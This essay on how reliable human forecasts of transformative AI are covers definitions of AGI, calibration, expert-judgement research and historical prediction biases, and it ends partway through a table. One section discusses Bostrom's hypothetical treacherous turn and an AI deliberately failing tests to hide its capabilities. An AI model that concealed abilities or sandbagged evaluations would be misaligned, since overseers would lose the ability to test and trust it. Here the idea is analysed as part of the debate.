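# How reliable human forecasts of transformative AI are, and what cognitive bias does to them

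## What is being forecast, and why the forecasts are hard to test

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People have been predicting machines of roughly that power since the 1950s. A forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities for several dates, is called a timeline. Governments, companies and charities now plan around timelines. Most can't be checked before the event, so their reliability has to be judged by the reasoning behind them and by whether errors of human judgement (cognitive biases) make the dates too early, make them too late, or spread them more widely.

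### The terms, and how they move a date

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) compared transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions and added three conditions that are easier to check. AI would count as transformative if it met any one of them. The first is that it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. The second is that it could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. The third is that a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition by itself. AI could meet these conditions without having the full range of human abilities.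 Other writers have used the term more loosely. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some mean a change like the one electricity brought, and others mean something far more drastic.

Surveys share a core definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, but each specifies the details differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in use, ranging from AI that does "most economically valuable work" as well as people do to AI that automates nearly all of AI research. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual field.

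The singularity is the predicted point at which self-improving AI makes progress too fast for people to follow. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) traces the idea to Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines than people can. In the version debated in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and the resulting AIs soon far surpass human intelligence.

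The choice among these targets can move a forecast date by years. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI and another, with stricter criteria, on the first "general" AI. At one point in 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the strict one. By mid-November or later, the strict date had moved up to April 2030. The betting site Manifold reproduces the strict criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Among other things, a system must get through a two-hour conversation with human judges who are trying to expose it as an AI and may send images and audio as well as text. A third Metaculus question asks how long superintelligence will take after weak AGI, and the forecast was 28 months. Added to September 2027, that gives January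 2030, ten months before the November 2030 forecast for the first general AI. This doesn't show that any individual forecaster was inconsistent, because fewer people answered the third question and medians can't simply be added. But it does show that a forecast of "AGI by 2030" is imprecise unless it specifies what counts as AGI.

Forecasters also differ over which stage they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. Productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after its first adoption. They add that software spreads much faster, so the gap may be shorter this time. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could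 both be right.

### A date, a probability, a conditional

A forecast can be just a date. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the report gives no definition of AGI with the prediction.

A single date also hides how a forecaster spreads probability across years. Suppose someone gives 25% to next year and 15% to each of the several years after that. Next year is the most likely single year, but the median, the point at which the total passes one half, comes two years later. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, had a similar gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author's median for the explosive phase had slipped to 2028 before publication, but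 the title kept 2027 because it was still the most likely year. Several newspapers later compared an old most likely year with a new median and overstated how far the team's forecast had moved, according to the Longterm Wiki.

The second form, a probability by a date, avoids this. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and Open Philanthropy later restated this as at least 10% by 2036. He held the 10% "with moderate robustness" and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of 1% or more.

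The third form is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability that B will follow if A happens. METR (2025), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, piloted one with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on world events. The main question was whether AI progress would at least triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute expresses all progress, including better methods, as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain with the old methods. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had already outdone human researchers at month-long,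 open-ended projects, the experts hardly moved, to 20.5%, and the superforecasters went up to 18%. With so few people these numbers are only suggestive, but they indicate something that asking each group for a date would have hidden, which is that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good and little about what would follow for the pace of research.

Some forecasts that look unconditional also depend on a condition. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median expert date of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%.

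### What anyone can score, and when

Forecasters say a question resolves when its answer becomes known. Some questions about AI resolve quickly. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR publishes that measurement, so anyone can score the forecasts in early 2027.

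A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain date can't be proved wrong by AGI's absence until that date has passed. Given a definition of AGI, "AGI by the end of 2027" could be proved wrong on 1 January 2028, just as Alan Turing's 1950 estimate for the year 2000 could be checked when that year came. A forecast of 2050 can't be tested this way for another 24 years, and the forecaster may never learn the result.

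Other predictions may never resolve. If AI does not come to match researchers on month-long projects, nobody will be able to test the 18% forecast that was conditional on it. Metaculus has a 1% forecast on the question "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", but if the answer is yes, nobody will be left to record it. A prediction with undefined terms may also never resolve, because its author and its critics can each claim to be right.

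The usual remedy for a vague forecast is to rewrite it until it has an observable consequence. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) recommends this. It contrasts Ray Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which needs no rewriting, with a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which readers can't check without returning to the original paper to find out what would count as one. But the rewritten question may no longer be the one people cared about. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agree that it exists. This guarantees an answer, but it means forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion of the machines.

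### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

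The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasts that tell one event from another. For a single forecast it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Saying 50% every time always earns 0.25. A forecaster's record is the average over many questions.

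The rule has a useful property. If the true chance of an event is q, the score that a forecast of p can expect works out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters score best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The second part comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster cannot remove it.

A single event cannot show whether one person's probability was right, because luck affects the score. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 60%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.30, where lower is better. But the event happens three times in ten, and then the second forecaster scores better, 0.16 against 0.49. Over ten independent events of this kind, the second forecaster comes out ahead about 15% of the time, and over fifty, about 1%. AGI will arrive at most once,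 and the outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, since anyone who gave another probability can say that the unlikely thing occurred.

Forecasts of very small probabilities are much harder to test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters. One always knows the true probability, and the other is identical except that they never go below 1%. If the two judge separate sets of events, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster has the better Brier score. This problem affects predictions of human extinction, the subject of the paper, more than predictions of timelines, where forecasters usually disagree over numbers like 20% and 60%.

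A natural substitute for a direct test is the forecasters' record on other questions. Sarma and colleagues note that the pooled Metaculus forecast is well calibrated on resolved questions, but warn that this does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent. The field also has too few resolved forecasts of its own to show how reliable they are.

### Two positions

Some people argue that human reasoning is unsuited to forecasting transformative AI. People learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Forecasters of AGI have never had this feedback, and intelligence and technical knowledge don't make up for the lack of it. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the task does not suit expert judgement. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor allow only three ways to back up a probability: similar past cases, a trusted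 theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. There are no similar cases and no theory for the first machine to surpass human intelligence, so any forecast of it is a guess, and stating it as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is. On this view, confidence should be low in every timeline, including the distant ones, even when many experts agree, because they may all share the same errors.

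The opposing camp blames untrained intuition, because people extend the recent past in a straight line while AI has been growing by a constant factor. The physicist Albert Bartlett, whom El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite, considered the failure to grasp exponential growth the greatest weakness of the human species. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three, but someone who adds the first year's gain twice more expects only 22-fold growth. This camp therefore prefers measured trends to intuition. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and the guest on *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, points to the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which he describes as doubling every three to four months. The recent record fits this explanation, since Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone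 underestimated it* that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The camp also argues that a measured trend provides feedback that a lone forecaster lacks, because each new AI system tests it, and that a trend that has held through many such tests deserves confidence. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended several measured trends in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and concluded that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

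## The argument that human reasoning is too unreliable for such predictions

The case for distrusting every timeline comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge reliably only where they discover their errors soon enough to learn from them.
2. Nobody discovers an error in a prediction of superintelligence soon enough to learn from it.
3. Predictions of superintelligence therefore deserve little confidence.

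This argument does not imply that superintelligence is far away or impossible. It can take a long time for a mistaken forecast to be corrected, as the example of the American historian Henry Adams shows. Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to technology and to thought itself, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He died in 1918, 107 years before that deadline. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count him among the forerunners of the people who now predict a singularity.

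### What makes an expert worth trusting

Some psychologists had found that experts make biased, poor decisions, while others had found that experts outdo novices at nearly everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the people they had studied. The first group had looked mainly at professions that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while the second had looked at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. In his view, expertise depends on knowledge, temperament, thinking skills and good strategies, but also on having a task that allows skill to develop. He found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they do some parts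 of their work well and other parts badly.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs that regularly go with what happens next, and the person must have long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, and when researchers questioned them closely, they found that the nurses were using some signs not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders see prices every day but lack valid cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price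 would already have changed it. Discovering one's errors is therefore necessary for skill but not sufficient. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable.

Weather forecasters' accuracy depends heavily on what they are forecasting. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed human forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found them highly accurate, about as good as a statistical model's. Accuracy differed much more between the two tasks than between forecasters. Forecasters do worse at predicting hail. If AI forecasting is similar, accuracy will depend more on the question than on the expert.

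Of the forecasts studied in this research, long-range political forecasts are the most similar to AI timelines. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from highly educated specialists and found, many years later, that they had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because they think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since some inputs to AI have grown far more regularly than politics unfolds. For example, Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, a wildly successful prediction.

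Armstrong and Sotala also used both lines of research to list ten task properties that help or hurt experts. In 2012 they thought only one clearly favoured AI forecasters, namely that everyone expects them to make errors. The last column of the table shows where AI timeline forecasts stand on each property as of late 2026.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Timelines for transformative AI |
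|---|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing | Unfavourable: methods, budgets and policies change from month to month |
| they judge objects | they judge behaviour | Mixed: AI is an object, but its arrival depends on what companies, investors and governments do |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it | Unfavourable: definitions of AGI differ |
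| the problem is fairly predictable | it is not | Disputed: some trends are steady, but nobody knows what point on them amounts to AGI |
| people expect some errors | people expect hardly any | Favourable |
| the task repeats | the task is unique | Unfavourable: AGI can arrive for the first time only once |
| they get feedback | they get none | Unfavourable for the final date, favourable for forecasts a few months ahead |
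| objective analysis is possible | they have only impressions | Mixed: tests measure today's systems, but judgement connects the scores to AGI |
| the problem splits into parts | it does not | Partly favourable: computing power, methods and money allow separate forecasts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare | Better than in 2012: public models and pooled forecasts now exist |

Forecasters can address several of these, but others, such as the uniqueness of the task, are beyond anyone's control. Armstrong and Sotala advise forecasters to split the problem up, to build models and check them against data, and to practise on related questions that give feedback. They were surprised by how many of the forecasters they studied had done none of this.

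How predictable AGI is depends partly on what it takes to build. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning large amounts of work and money, from insight. People forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, involve plenty of creative work, but their announced release dates are seldom absurd, though often too early. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for 153 years. Few of them would have predicted a date for a proof, even though they knew what they were trying to prove. If AGI needs new ideas, nobody knows which ones, so a forecaster who counts only work and money has to argue that no ideas are missing.

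### Why knowing about AI is not enough

People who build AI systems get constant feedback on whether a new method works, but that may not make them good at predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a profession's tasks and not others, and they consider it the normal condition of experts. A financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well but not know whether its shares are underpriced. The gap between building AI and forecasting its effects may be wide. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend mostly on beliefs about history, such as how technologies develop over the long run and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Engineers learn little about either from training models.

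A strong feeling of knowing doesn't help people tell the two kinds of task apart. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would do. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he kept feeling that way even after seeing them. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people should judge an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's opportunity to learn that environment. Confidence mostly reflects how coherent a story is, and scant, repetitive evidence can make a very coherent story.

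Human judgement is also inconsistent. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. He then built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the model was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the clinician's rules consistently. A review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and formulas also favoured the formulas, which were more accurate in 63 comparisons and less accurate in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

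Replacing the forecaster with a formula would at least remove the effect of mood, but there are no past arrivals of AGI on which to tune one. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for a good formula include a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon make it obsolete. A bank that wants to predict which loans will fail has all of these.

This research supports a narrower premise than the argument needs. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the judgements that come to mind without calculation. People can reason reliably without feedback on a prediction if the theory behind it has been well tested. An astronomer who will not live to see an eclipse in 2150 can still predict it with near certainty, because the theory has passed many tests on other eclipses. Forecasters of superintelligence have no theory tested in this way, so the premise does apply to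 their judgement, including their judgement about where measured trends lead.

### Compounding error

A different objection concerns the length of the arguments. A prediction of superintelligence usually needs several things to be true, and small doubts add up. If a forecast depends on six independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all six hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

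Every step looks solid, and yet the whole is probably false.

The arithmetic is right, but the steps of a real argument are rarely independent. The correct figure for each later step is its probability given that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has matched human researchers, for example, then the chips were good enough and investors did not run out of money, so some of the obstacles to the next step are already gone. If each of the six steps is 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 74%. The first step has no earlier steps to make it more likely. If it stays at 80% and the other five are at 95%, the result is 62%. When six steps are separately estimated at 80% and we don't know how they are connected, the chance of all six could be anything from zero to 80%. An early success can also make a later step less likely, for example by alarming governments into stopping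 it.

There may also be more than one route to human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had set out a three-step argument: human-level AI will come, it will lead to AI above the human level, and that will lead to AI far above it. Each step assumes that no catastrophe or deliberate decision prevents it, and the first may take centuries. He wanted anyone who denied the conclusion to say which step they rejected. Chalmers (2012) points out in *The Singularity* that the first step needs only one sound argument. If copying a human brain in software would produce human-level AI, it doesn't matter whether artificial evolution would. If two independent routes each have a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is a little over 45%. The chance is lower if the routes share steps, because one failure can block both. Armstrong and Sotala also warn that a forecaster needs good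 grounds for believing in several separate routes.

The physicist Michael Nielsen used a chain of this kind to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits the prediction into three events. A is the creation of computers at least as intelligent as humans within 100 years. B is that these computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people. C is that this changes the world beyond recognition, which is what Nielsen means by the singularity. Since C requires B and B requires A,

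p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen then allows a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for A, the same for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. The lowest values multiply to 0.2% and the highest to 73%, both of which he regards as extreme. With narrower ranges for a person with moderate views, he gets roughly 1% to 50%.

Nielsen avoids extreme probabilities because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He argues that giving human-level AI within a century a 1% chance would require an insight into human thought that nobody has, while giving it a 99% chance would require ruling out both an unknown obstacle and a collapse of civilisation.

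This is a good argument against extreme numbers for a single step, but the totals depend on how many steps Nielsen used. If he had divided the same story into six steps and allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each, the range would have run from one in a million to 53%. His claim that even a determined sceptic should arrive at one in 500 therefore depends partly on his choice of three steps. He also set the ranges by his own judgement in 2011, and progress since then has made the low end for human-level AI much harder to defend.

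### An AI that hides what it can do

Some critics think the evidence itself could be worthless. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, starts from an old argument against the existence of God. A good and all-powerful God would permit suffering only for some greater good. Much suffering seems to serve no such purpose, so it probably serves none, and such a God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons humans can't see, and that we know too little about good and evil to conclude that suffering probably serves no purpose just because it seems to serve none.

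Danaher finds the same kind of argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that good behavior in a closed test environment may not show that a powerful AI is safe to release. A hostile AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. It might also fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. In both debates, someone appeals to a mind far beyond ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they look.

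Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to paralysis, because a believer who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree can't know whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom. If an AI can hide its abilities, no test of any AI is reassuring, and a dangerous one may already exist. One response is to reject this as absurd and keep trusting careful tests, as people trust that the sun will rise. The other is to accept it, which would mean that the danger is worse than Bostrom claims and that all AI research should stop. Danaher endorses neither response, and says that legitimate concerns about AI can survive his criticism.

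The choice is less stark if tests can be weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks an AI is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. A harmless AI always passes the test, and a hostile one hides its aims well enough to pass 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the AI is hostile falls from 50% to 37.5%. It would stay at 50% only if a hostile AI always passed, so the possibility Bostrom raises makes the test worthless only in that case, though a very capable AI might come close to it.

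An AI that failed tests on purpose would make progress look slower than it was, so forecasters who relied on its scores would expect superintelligence later than it would arrive.

### The charge of faith

The harshest version of the argument is that predictions of the singularity are not rational beliefs at all. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord 2011, expanded with Bello in 2012) distinguishes three bases for believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen. Rationalists require a proof or at least a strong deductive argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. The paper concludes that people who expect a singularity are fideists, because the arguments for one fail and nobody has perceived one. It accepts that such faith may be acceptable in religion but holds that it has no place in science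 or engineering.

The label doesn't fit people who have arguments, even bad ones. A commenter in the online thread *Charlie Stross* made this objection, noting that Bringsjord and his co-authors had set out to debunk arguments for the singularity. Someone persuaded by a faulty argument is mistaken but still has reasons for the belief. The three categories also leave out most of what people know about the future. A weather forecast is good evidence about tomorrow, even though it is neither a proof nor a perception of it.

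Selmer Bringsjord also tried to refute Chalmers's argument directly. He argued that ordinary computers cannot create machines that compute things no ordinary computer can, so AI can never rise far above the human level. Chalmers replied that mice and Einstein may both fall within the range of ordinary computation, which leaves plenty of room above Einstein. He saw little reason to think that human brains exceed that range, and added that if they do, they must use some natural process that engineers might also use.

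Bringsjord and Bringsjord based part of their case for fideism on something observable. As evidence against the singularity, they wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that attempts natural conversation. Machines now converse far better than toddlers do. That doesn't establish that a singularity is coming, but by the paper's own empirical standard, machines' conversational ability no longer counts against the prediction as it did in 2011.

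The accusation has more force against claims of inevitability. Fisher and Severini contrast the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Bostrom. Kurzweil calls the singularity humanity's "destiny" and traces its approach back to the Big Bang, while Bostrom considers a radical transformation likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Bostrom has to defend only a probability, but Kurzweil has to show that nothing could prevent the singularity, which no trend can establish.

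### How far the argument reaches

Anyone who accepts the two premises must also apply them to denials. "There will be no AGI this century" is a prediction that nobody can confirm before 2101, and the people who make it have had no more feedback than those who expect AGI in 2027. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because no one can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. To conclude that AGI will never arrive, they would also need to predict future mathematics, which is as hard to forecast as AGI. Distrust of human judgement is therefore a reason to doubt both a firm date and a firm "never", but what probability to assign instead is a separate problem.

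The broadest version of the argument is self-defeating. If human reasoning were unreliable wherever nobody can check the result, the sceptic's reasoning about AI forecasts would be unreliable too, and there would be no more reason to trust the sceptic than the forecaster. The narrower version avoids this problem because it rests on cases where researchers did check the results, such as the clinicians' diagnoses and Tetlock's political forecasts. Applying those findings to AI still requires judging how similar the tasks are, so a sceptic can reasonably say that timelines are probably unreliable, but not that they certainly are.

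The premise that errors stay hidden is also only partly true. Armstrong and Sotala concede that some forecasters make intermediate predictions that can be checked. Plans to copy a brain in software imply intermediate results that researchers can look for, and Kurzweil has made many partial predictions that others can score. Forecasts of how long a task AI will complete by the end of a given year can be checked within months, and someone who keeps getting these right deserves some trust on the next year's tasks. But because of fractionated expertise, a good record on task length is little evidence of skill at judging whether AI that can do month-long projects will design its own successors, or how quickly it would change an economy.

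## Which biases have been found in dated predictions of AI

A bias in AI forecasts should leave a pattern in the published dates. Optimism, for instance, would make most of the dates too early, and a wish to live to see the event would make them vary with the forecaster's age. Several researchers have looked for such patterns in predictions made since the 1950s. Most of the patterns they expected are weak or missing, and the best-supported one concerns who publishes a date at all.

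### Early misses

Much of AI forecasting's bad reputation comes from a small set of quotations. Working for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources and found that some were milder in context and that the supposed author of one had denied making it.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found the sentence in a text from that year, though it is often dated to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so it isn't clear that he was predicting AGI. The technical claim was still wrong, because the machines of 1980 could not do most human work. Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was more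 clearly wrong, since a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecast for AI. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that a machine far beyond any human intellect would exist before 2000, and in 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed. The 1965 forecast was only a probability above one half, but the series as a whole looks optimistic.

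The most extreme quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky was optimistic about AI, and wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

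In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, and he wanted to be specific, so he also gave a range. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

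Even accurate quotations of this kind can't show that forecasters as a group were too optimistic. Until AGI exists, the only dates for it that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A prediction of 2200 or "never" may be further off, but nobody can show it yet, so a list of failed predictions will leave out pessimists however common they were. Predictions of milestones that AI has already reached don't have this problem, and some of them were too late. A commenter on Armstrong's first write-up of his data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), expected computers to master the board game Go by about 2030. A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

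Hindsight also makes the early optimists look more foolish than they were. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment on whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent, and telling people to ignore hindsight made no difference. Muehlhauser thought that if he had spent under fifteen hours studying the question in the 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he thought he would probably have sided with sceptics such as the engineer John Pierce, who responded to Minsky's predictions in 1961 by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

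### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger sample than the famous quotations. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on their behalf and found 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Many were arguments that AI was impossible or needed some new idea. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50% probability, and the median answer if the prediction came from a survey. When someone had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because such cases were few and split about evenly between the two. He published the whole list in *AI timeline prediction data* and invited readers to make their own estimates. The list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in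 2207, which he no longer believed.

These rules affect the results. If one forecaster says that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years", they may mean much the same thing, but taking the midpoint of the second statement puts them fifty years apart. This example comes from *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reworking of the data by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The group removed duplicates and survey results, which left 65 predictions, and recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037, whereas Armstrong's method gave 2030.

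The predicted dates are widely scattered under either method. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between experts were common, so many of the experts must be wrong by decades. This scatter does not by itself show bias. If forecasters err equally in both directions, the median forecast can be accurate even when most individual forecasts are poor.

### Dating AI to one's own death

One explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope AI will save them from dying. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers and live on in them. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. A colleague who later described the talk wrote that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.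 In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned the observation into a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. As stated in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime.

Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported. A forty-year-old who expects AI in fifteen years satisfies it even if thoughts of death played no part in the prediction. About half the forecasters in Kelly's own collection expected to see the singularity, a count that assumes they would all live to 100. Maes's version is easier to test because it implies that predicted dates cluster around the forecaster's expected death.

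Predicted dates for AI don't cluster around the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the gaps between predicted AI and expected death were spread evenly over sixty years, about nine of the 55 would fall within that ten-year window by chance. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, older forecasters would also predict shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. This rules out a strong link to the forecaster's own death, though a general wish for AI to come soon could still bias forecasters of any age.

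### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts'. Of the 62 predictions they called "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. So did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). If this were right, it would be hard to say what the experts' knowledge had contributed.

But the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how forecasters had reached their dates, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", and exactly 62 predictions had the last label. That label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who offered a model or an argument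 would have counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, a leading AI theorist, was classed as a non-expert for this reason, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert. Good and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake.

Armstrong then compared forecasters by occupation, using an edited version of the data:

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
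|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
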